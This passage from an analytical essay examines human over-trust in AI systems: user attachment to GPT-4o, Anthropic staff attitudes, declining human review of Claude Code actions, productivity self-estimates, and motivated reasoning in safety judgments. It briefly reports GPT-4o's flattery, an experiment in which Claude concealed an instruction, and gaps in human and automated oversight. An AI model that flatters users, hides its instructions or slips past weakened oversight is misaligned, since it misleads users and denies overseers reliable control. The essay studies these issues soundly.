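The protesters could reasonably say that they were defending something useful. They had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded and had adapted their work to it. Some were paying customers, and OpenAI had taken away part of what they paid for. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake". People can also resent losing a product without loving it. Platformer compares the episode to Google Docs, whose team told the column's author that they rarely changed anything because users hate change.

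People can defend a model without over-trusting it. One user in Lai's sample, who objected to GPT-5's manner, wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

The case is weaker for emotional support than for work like advertising copy, which users can show to a client. In a widely shared Reddit post, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and they may well have been right. But OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, so some of what people missed may have been flattery. In the experiments described earlier, flattery made users feel better supported, so their own reports are not good evidence that GPT-4o helped them.

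### Attachment as an obstacle to safety changes

If users can make a company restore a model within three days, they might also be able to stop it from making a model safer. Supporters of this view imagine a lab or regulator finding that a model is harming people and wanting to change its behavior. The users most attached to the model would notice first and object most loudly, and the company would give way because it needs their business. On this view, the time left to make such a change gets shorter as attachment spreads, and robots that people live with could shorten it further. Supporters want companies to measure attachment before it becomes too strong to overrule, and to phase models out gradually while the old and new versions run side by side.

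#Keep4o supports only part of this argument. OpenAI did give way quickly, but it gave up little by offering the old model again, and it had presented GPT-5 as a better product, not as an emergency safety measure. A regulator wouldn't lose subscribers. The protest didn't save GPT-4o in the end either, since OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the demand because most users, who didn't pay, couldn't choose it. Still, the protesters won a delay of about six months and not a veto.

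The proposed gradual transition would keep the faulty version in use, and six months could be a long time if the model were dangerous. Platformer, whose author has a partner at Anthropic, recommends that labs give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Labs and users would then have to agree on when that exception applied, and users attached to the model might be the last to accept that it did.

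### The Discord dispute

In late 2025, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, fell out over Claude with a group of gay gamers he helped moderate on the chat service Discord. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*, the members voted to restrict Claude to its own channel, and Clinton overrode them.

Members who spoke to the outlet anonymously said the once lively server was now largely deserted. They blamed the chatbot and Clinton's behaviour after launching it. One said the episode showed how willing AI executives were to ignore other people's consent.

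Clinton told the community, "We're bringing a new kind of sentience into existence." The security podcaster sambowne (2025) reproduced more of the statement in *Infosec Decoded Season 5 #99*. Clinton said that Anthropic had published research showing that its models had groups of neurons very similar to those in humans, and that they "experience something like anxiety and fear". Clinton also suggested that the models might have some degree of moral status.

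This looks like identification. Clinton spoke of what "we" were creating, and put Claude's access to the server above the wishes of people who had voted to limit it. But there are more ordinary explanations. Clinton may have expected the members to change their minds once they had tried the bot, and volunteer moderators overrule votes on many other matters. The account of the damage comes from people on the losing side, and servers also go quiet for other reasons.

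The remarks also don't show that Clinton over-trusted Claude. The claim that a system may feel fear is about its welfare, and a person could believe it while thinking the system unreliable or dangerous. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared the company's LaMDA model sentient in 2022, raised a similar question about moral status. Clinton's job of protecting Anthropic's systems from attack also requires a good deal of suspicion. The dispute shows that a senior member of a lab's security staff can hold strong views about a model's inner life and press the model on reluctant people, but it provides no evidence of how Clinton judges the model's faults or what Clinton's colleagues think.

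### A reporter among Anthropic staff

Some of those colleagues describe similar findings more cautiously. Josh Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, told Claude to keep mentioning bananas and to hide that it had been told to. When Batson asked about the bananas, Claude's reply described a nervous cough. Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that a tool for inspecting the model's internal activity showed associations with anxiety, but also with playful performance, as though Claude was treating the exchange as a game. Another researcher, the neuroscientist Jack Lindsey, said that nothing mystical was going on but that the model's growing ability to report on its own internal states was starting to feel "pretty spooky".

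Lewis-Kraus found a company whose staff trusted one another and shared a sense of mission. The programme's presenter, Tonya Mosley, highlighted his observation that nobody there likes lying to Claude. He gave the practical reason that future models learn from what people write about how labs treat them, and a capable model that had learned to distrust people would be hard to deal with. Affection could also be a reason. Staff still have to deceive Claude, because many tests work only if it mistakes a made-up situation for a real one.

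Staff also seemed to enjoy making Claude fail. When Anthropic put it in charge of a small shop in the company cafeteria, employees tried to order fentanyl and medieval weapons, invented discount codes and talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. They would probably have had less fun if they had felt that Claude's failures reflected badly on them. But little was at stake in a cafeteria shop, and Claude's mistakes are easier to laugh at over lunch than in front of a customer.

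Almost everyone Lewis-Kraus met thought that Anthropic and the whole industry were moving too fast, and some told him openly that both should slow down or stop. Their willingness to say this to a journalist suggests that staff don't defend everything their company does. Others argued that if Anthropic didn't build the technology responsibly, it would leave the field to more power-hungry competitors. This argument divides the world into "us" and "them", and it could make a fault in Claude seem less important than the danger of a rival winning. A person can hold both views, openly criticizing the pace of AI while being protective of Claude.

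The interview can't show how common that is. Lewis-Kraus had months to notice things a survey would miss, but he worked on the two floors open to visitors, with "gracious and gentle and firm" minders from the company's public relations staff. He didn't compare Anthropic with another lab, or how its staff judged Claude with how they judged another company's model. The mutual trust he describes might discourage people from questioning one another's safety claims, or it might let someone laugh about seventeen bugs in thirteen statements.

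## What heavy use does to checking and self-assessment

A developer can stop checking a model's work just because she uses it constantly and nothing goes wrong, even if she doesn't like the model or take its side. Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so a heavy user may see it take thousands of actions, nearly all of them harmless.

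### How uneventful use weakens checking

As people get used to a system, they check it less often, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. The checks they still do can also get worse. People who search luggage scans or medical images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, probably in part because they get used to answering "nothing there". Users of a more reliable system see fewer errors, so they get less practice at catching them.

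Psychologists use the broader term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. People can show it on their first day with a system, whereas habituation takes time. An experiment with Claude Code gives some idea of how much each contributes.

Claude Code used to require the user's permission for each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these requests for many subscribers with an automated check that blocks risky actions. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people reviewed the requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, a permission request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an over-reliance rate of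 about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation can't explain why more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command at the start, before they had had much time to get bored. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own code was at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any harm.

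In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they haven't stopped paying attention in general. A developer is more likely to have opinions about a plan than about the fortieth request to run a command. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and by June 2026 nearly half had written a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking.

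The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Human reviewers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding them to the check would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. On these numbers, Anthropic had a good case for the change. But a developer who no longer reads commands has to trust the check, and someone has to look for its mistakes. Outside testers from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for two weeks with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. The check is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review Claude's actions.

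### Effort, attitudes and first impressions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, tested more directly what makes reviewers accept wrong answers. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant judged ten suggestions, but only the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven were wrong.

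Half of the participants had the extra work of typing in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They missed more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This trade-off is fine if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but in safety work a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm.

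A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors, while the more sceptical half were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something other than scepticism may have made people more careful. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate automated systems. Their worry is reasonable, but the participants were online crowd workers.

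The experiment also contains evidence against rapid habituation. Half of the participants saw three correct suggestions at the start and the other half saw three wrong ones, and this made no clear difference to how they judged the rest. Three correct suggestions are apparently not enough to make people careless, though a much longer run might be. Participants did speed up, from an average of 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 seconds on the rest, but this could be because they were learning the task.

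The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. A chance of a bonus for the most accurate reviewers didn't help, perhaps because extra effort does little for someone who doesn't understand the rules.

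People do respond to errors they see. In an experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for chances to use it, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21.

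The bids moved in the right direction, but not far. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents in the three groups, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids dropped by six. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. By this standard they relied too little on the good tool, so people don't always start out over-trusting. They were also told about every failure, unlike a developer who has stopped opening the logs.

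### What experienced users of coding agents do

Usage logs can show what happens over months instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next pause.

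Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This change could well be an improvement, given how badly the paid testers did at approving single commands.

The interruption rate is only a loose measure of vigilance, though. Claude sorted a large sample of interruptions by likely cause. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from people who had already got enough help. Users also have to be watching to interrupt. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

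The logs also don't prove that experience changed anyone. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably given up long before then. The enthusiasts who stayed may have been ready to approve everything from the start.

On difficult tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but users could come to rely on them instead of looking for problems themselves. Users who do will miss the faults that the model doesn't detect or doesn't report.

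Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had become complacent, or because there was less to correct.

### When less checking is reasonable

Whether a user can safely check less depends on how many errors get through:

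missed errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of outputs a model produces, e is the share that contain an error, c is the share the user checks, and d is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. Suppose N is 1,000 and d is 70%.

| | Error rate | Share checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 5% | 80% | 28 | 22 |
| Same model, half the checking | 5% | 40% | 14 | 36 |
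| Better model, half the checking | 2.5% | 40% | 7 | 18 |

If a user halves her checking and the model stays the same, 14 more errors get through. If the model's error rate also halves, fewer errors get through than before. The break-even error rate is about 3.1%, and below that she can check half as much without letting more errors through. A fall in checking is therefore a sign of over-trust only when she has no good reason to believe the model has improved.

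A user's own experience is a poor guide to how reliable a model is. If she halves her checking, the number of errors she finds might fall from 28 to 14, even though the model is as unreliable as before. If she counts the errors but not the checks, the model will seem twice as good, which gives her a reason to check even less. Habituation can turn into over-trust in this way. She can avoid this by dividing the errors she finds by the number of outputs she checks, but few people keep such records of their own work.

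The detection rate d matters as much as the amount of checking. A user who approves or rejects 80% of outputs but, like the paid testers, catches only 13.6% of the errors she looks at will miss about 45 of the 50 errors, though she would look diligent in her lab's records. Detection may also get harder as models improve, if the obvious mistakes disappear first. If the better model's errors were all of the kind that Beck and colleagues' participants caught 31% of the time, the last row of the table would have 22 missed errors instead of 18, and the better model would no longer have a benefit.

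The formula assumes that people choose which outputs to check at random, but a sensible user won't. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs are difficult and contain 40 of the 50 errors. If she checks all 200 and another 200 of the easy ones, she is still checking only 40% of the total, but she misses about 20 errors, slightly fewer than the careful user who checked twice as many at random. This works only if she can tell which outputs are difficult.

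Producing more outputs can undo all of these gains. If the better model lets her produce 2,000 outputs in the time 1,000 used to take, and she checks 40% of them, she misses 36 errors, as many as with the old model.

### How Anthropic's staff delegate

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. They described going back and forth with the model and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high.

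Taken at face value, this is evidence against widespread over-trust among lab staff. But the answers were not anonymous, and the people most interested in Claude may have been the most likely to reply. Anthropic points out that employees may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them. They may also have understated how much they delegate, since people at a company that talks so much about safety may not want to tell a colleague that they don't read their code. Respondents also understood "fully delegate" differently, with some perhaps taking it to mean no checking and others only light supervision.

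The company's logs show that staff supervised Claude Code less closely as it worked. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions it took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks got harder over the same period. Staff may have checked finished work as thoroughly as before, but the session logs would not necessarily show this.

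Staff mostly gave sensible reasons for handing work over. They delegated tasks when the results were easy to verify or when mistakes would not matter much, which leaves more time to check the rest. They also delegated tasks that bored them, but a task being boring doesn't indicate how well the model will do it, and the person will probably find checking the result boring too.

Several interviewees described their trust growing over time. One engineer compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute. Similarly, they first asked Claude to write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they knew. This is a natural way to start, because the tool helps most where the user knows least, but it also means the engineer formed their early impressions of Claude on work where they were poorly equipped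 to spot mistakes.

Heavy use may also lower the share of errors that users catch. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by letting Claude write the code. One employee worried less about losing the skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely. Some engineers now do certain tasks by hand to stay in practice, while another said cheerfully that their own skills were fading and no longer needed. All the evidence for lost skills is self-reported, and other staff said they were learning faster than before.

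Colleagues may also be catching fewer mistakes. One employee said 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, which gives colleagues fewer chances to notice when a question rests on a mistake. However, about half of the staff said their teams worked together much as before.

These answers describe work with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about a year before the automated check replaced permission requests. The 0 to 20% figure is probably too low now, but there is no obvious reason why people whose skills are fading would no longer find it difficult to supervise a model.

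### Whether developers know how much AI helps them

To decide how much of a model's work to check, a developer needs to know how well the model is doing, but she can't count the errors she misses. The time she saves should be easier to judge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR tested whether developers could judge it. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Before starting each task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and at the end of the study they estimated how much AI had helped.

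The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The tools made the developers about 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

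One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI has to guess how long she would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the model's output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could make the time feel shorter. Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence for this explanation.

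The trial doesn't show that using the tools caused the misjudgment, because the developers were too optimistic before they started and slightly less so after weeks of use. Their estimates were still wrong, but outside experts were further off. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI labs, so this is one of the few results that bear directly on lab staff, although the paper doesn't give their forecasts separately.

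A developer might overestimate how much time a model saves and still doubt that its code is safe. These developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they did not trust it blindly.

### Why the slowdown does not describe current tools

The slowdown itself is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. The developers were also experts on big, complicated projects, where AI could help least. The researchers warned at the time that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

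METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that AI now appeared to cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the apparent cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust either estimate.

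METR had trouble measuring the speed-up from AI because developers no longer wanted to work without it. More of them declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. These choices removed the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

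A refusal to work without AI could be a sign of dependence or a sensible response to a useful tool. Either way, it makes over-trust harder to measure. To learn whether people overestimate a tool, researchers need some of them to work without it, and the heaviest users are the least willing to.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot study, avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program for training models run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how fast the tools are changing, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*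 (2026) used evidence from inside the lab to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

Even so, developers who say today that AI makes them faster are very probably right. The 2025 trial is still relevant because developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed differed from METR's measurements by about 40 percentage points. Whether the gap is as large now is unknown, since METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and measurements from the same developers.

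### What technical workers report in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked them separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The median estimate for speed was 3x, while the median estimates for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three differently worded questions.

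The two can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her work for the week would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so she could truthfully say she was working almost four times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on a website, and the website may be worth very little to her project. Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. METR suspects that answers to Anthropic's surveys are too high for this reason.

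Even the value figures may be inflated. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could examine the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The survey also used a convenience sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to reply.

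METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of work from other respondents, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to its own staff.

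If that explanation is right, people can correct for over-trust once they have seen it measured in people like themselves. METR could test part of that explanation by telling a random half of its next respondents about the 2025 result before they answer. Lower estimates in that half would show that knowing the result affects people's answers, but not whether it makes them more accurate or just more cautious.

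Employees' self-assessments matter because labs use staff surveys to judge how much their models speed up AI research, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR recommends that labs ask managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on each person's view of their own work. Managers can see what a whole team produces, but they may also have more to gain or lose from the answer.

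## Motivated reasoning among people with a stake in the system

A person who wants a particular answer can convince herself of it without lying to anyone, even when she checks carefully.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

The standard account of motivated reasoning, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), distinguishes between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate think harder and use whichever methods they consider most appropriate. People who want a particular conclusion draw on the memories, rules and methods most likely to lead them to it.

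People with a stake in a conclusion still try to be rational. In Kunda's account, they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, then work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. People who reason this way don't realise that they also know enough to argue the opposite, but they often give up the conclusion when the evidence against it is strong. A stake in an AI system should therefore distort judgment least when a model plainly fails a fixed test, and most when staff have to decide what an ambiguous result means.

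People's desires also affect how readily they accept evidence. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes two experiments that gave people accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and closer to the right amount after good news. Some paid money to avoid learning their exact score.

Critics in the 1970s had argued that results like these could be explained without a motive, because a flattering conclusion may fit what people already believe about themselves. But the bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank reflected nothing about the person. This suggests that the bias appears only when people care about the answer.

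People can also stop looking at a convenient moment. Suppose a safety test detects a dangerous tendency 70% of the time. If the model passes, the tester accepts the result. If it fails, she suspects a fault in the set-up, runs the test again and goes by the second result. Assuming the two runs are independent, a dangerous model now passes with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

instead of 0.3. Rerunning a surprising test is good practice, and every result she reports is real. The problem is that she reruns only the results she dislikes.

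### Roles that changed sincere judgments

The best evidence comes from experiments that assign the stake at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several that used a lawsuit. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same case file and guessed how much a judge had awarded. On average, plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as defendants. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the difference to participants evaluating the evidence selectively.

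*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy for self-serving bias on 98 business students, who argued in pairs, as plaintiff and defendant, over a $100,000 claim from a road accident. The students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close, so they had a reason to be accurate. Plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants. When both sides first listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap shrank to about $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier experiments, warning people about the bias had made no difference. Those who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

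A lab could use this exercise by asking the people who write a safety argument to list its weakest points before they sign it. It might work less well there because an honest list could delay a release, while the students lost nothing by writing one.

Auditors are a closer parallel to lab staff, since they have a professional duty to judge something that their client wants them to approve. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the cases were hypothetical,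 nobody's income depended on them, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In another of their experiments, 56 people who were not auditors advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private valuation and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. On average, the seller's advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyer's advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers' own estimates of how much their role had influenced them implied a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock et al., 2006) describes a similar problem, "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

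Advisers on a flat fee were about as biased as advisers whose pay depended on the sale price. With only about nine people per combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result suggests that taking away an employee's shares would not make her neutral. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who have argued for one side find its arguments easier to remember. That effect could bias a safety report just as much as motivated reasoning in the strict sense, which requires a wish to believe something.

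Forensic psychologists estimate danger, as do the people who write an AI lab's risk report. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on lawsuits, describes research in which psychologists gave criminal defendants higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had. It also describes a study in which law students were randomly assigned a side in practice appeals and came to think the evidence strongly favoured that side.

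### How denial spreads through a group

These experiments don't show what happens when colleagues share a stake and influence one another. The economist Bénabou modelled a group working on a joint project that receives bad news everyone can see. Each person either faces the news and stops working, or denies it and carries on.

The version below is simpler than Bénabou's. It ignores discounting over time and the effort of suppressing bad news, and it assumes that people in denial are completely convinced. Each person's payoff, before the cost of working, is

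payoff = V × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

A person's effort is 1 if they work and 0 if they stop. The project's value, V, is H if its prospects are good and L if they are bad. A person's payoff depends on their own work with weight α and on their colleagues' work with weight 1 − α. Working reduces their payoff by c.

People also feel hope or dread about the future, and s measures how much these feelings matter to them. If d is the share of colleagues in denial, then

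gain from denial = s × [H − (1 − α) × d × L] − (c − α × L)

The part multiplied by s is the comfort of denial. Someone in denial looks forward to H, while someone who accepts the news expects (1 − α) × d × L, the result of colleagues continuing with a bad project. The last bracket is the practical loss from working on that project. People deny the news when the comfort is greater than the loss.

Whether denial spreads among colleagues depends on whether those who carry on working do harm or good. If they do harm, the truth becomes more painful as more people deny it, so denial spreads. If their work still does some good, the truth becomes less painful as more people deny it, so others have less reason to join in.

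For example, let H = 10, α = 0.2 and s = 0.15, in made-up units. Suppose a harmful project has L = −5 and c = 0.8. If all of a person's colleagues are in denial, the comfort of joining them is 0.15 × (10 + 0.8 × 5) = 2.1 and the cost is 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so she joins them. The table compares this with a disappointing project that still has some value, with L = 2.5 and c = 1.85.

| Colleagues in denial | Harmful project: comfort and cost | Disappointing project: comfort and cost |
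|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 and 1.8: face the news | 1.5 and 1.35: deny it |
| Half | 1.8 and 1.8: indifferent | 1.35 and 1.35: indifferent |
| All | 2.1 and 1.8: deny it | 1.2 and 1.35: face the news |

In the harmful project, the group can end up with everyone in denial or no one. Nobody wants to be the first to deny the news, but once more than half the group does, the rest follow. In the disappointing project, the group settles with half its members in denial. Someone working alone on the harmful project, with α = 1, would face the news, because the comfort of denial would be 1.5 and the loss 5.8. In this example, people deny the news only because their outcomes depend on one another.

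Denial also tends to spread down a hierarchy. Workers can lose their jobs because of an over-optimistic manager, who has little to lose if they are over-optimistic. Workers therefore have more reason to adopt the manager's view than the reverse.

Bad news makes colleagues uncomfortable, so they may refuse to listen to the person who raises it. Yet when L is negative, they would have been better off agreeing to protect dissenters before the news arrived. Bénabou sees this as a reason to set up devil's advocates and whistleblower protections in advance.

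Bénabou expects collective denial to be most common in projects that combine new, complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster. Advanced AI fits this description. His model also predicts more denial when people have few ways to escape a bad outcome. Lab staff can often find another job, but moving to a rival would not protect them from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

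The model fits less well in assuming that everyone has seen the same clear bad news, because evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous. Two colleagues can disagree about it without either being in denial. The model shows how denial could develop in a lab, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

### Sincere belief or cynical selling

It's often hard to tell from people's public statements whether they believed in what they were selling. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. To find out whether mid-level managers in that business had known that a housing crash was coming, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what the managers did with their own homes.

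The researchers compared 400 managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes early, or at least avoided buying more.

They did neither. In 2005, managers who already owned a home bought a second or more expensive one at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the lawyers was not statistically significant. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than in New York. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' home investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

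The managers' incomes had risen sharply during the boom, so some may have bought homes because they had more to spend. But people who expected their bonuses to disappear might have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and the managers did not noticeably do so. They also sold many of the homes during the bust, which suggests they had expected the good years to last.

The findings are good evidence that many managers sincerely believed in the housing market, though Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any had used other investments to hedge against a fall. The managers may not have believed in every product they sold, and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called mortgage securities garbage. The study also can't show that pay caused the optimism, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have gone into the mortgage business. Perhaps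 nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available.

A lab could likewise publish a badly mistaken risk report that all its authors believed. Harsher penalties for dishonesty would not prevent this. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman raise the same objection to laws that try to make auditors objective by threatening them with prison, since people can't correct a bias they don't know they have.

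### What lab staff have at stake

Shares are the most obvious stake. A serious fault can delay a launch and lower the value of an employee's shares. Employees don't always sell when their company is in trouble. Bénabou notes that staff at the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. But whether lab staff sell their shares is a poor test of what they believe about safety, because they may keep them out of loyalty or because they expect the company to make money from a dangerous technology.

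Careers create another stake. A researcher known for a safety method has reason to hope that it works, and an employee's promotion may depend on managers who want to launch a product. People who joined a lab to make AI safer would find it painful to conclude that their employer was making it more dangerous. The longer they have worked there, the harder this is to accept, because it would mean they had spent those years badly. A lab can hardly exclude everyone who believes in its mission from a safety review, even if it excludes large shareholders.

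In 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote online that reasoning about safety research at labs was "extremely distorted". Asked for examples, Gao described incentives to do work that improved a model's abilities or helped the product, and not to think too hard about how a method that works today might fail later. Gao also said that staff tended to see anything that helped their company win as good, and considered this especially bad at Anthropic. Gao thought that lab staff made too many small changes to big projects instead of trying something ambitious, trusted what they could see over abstract arguments, and overestimated the value of inside knowledge.

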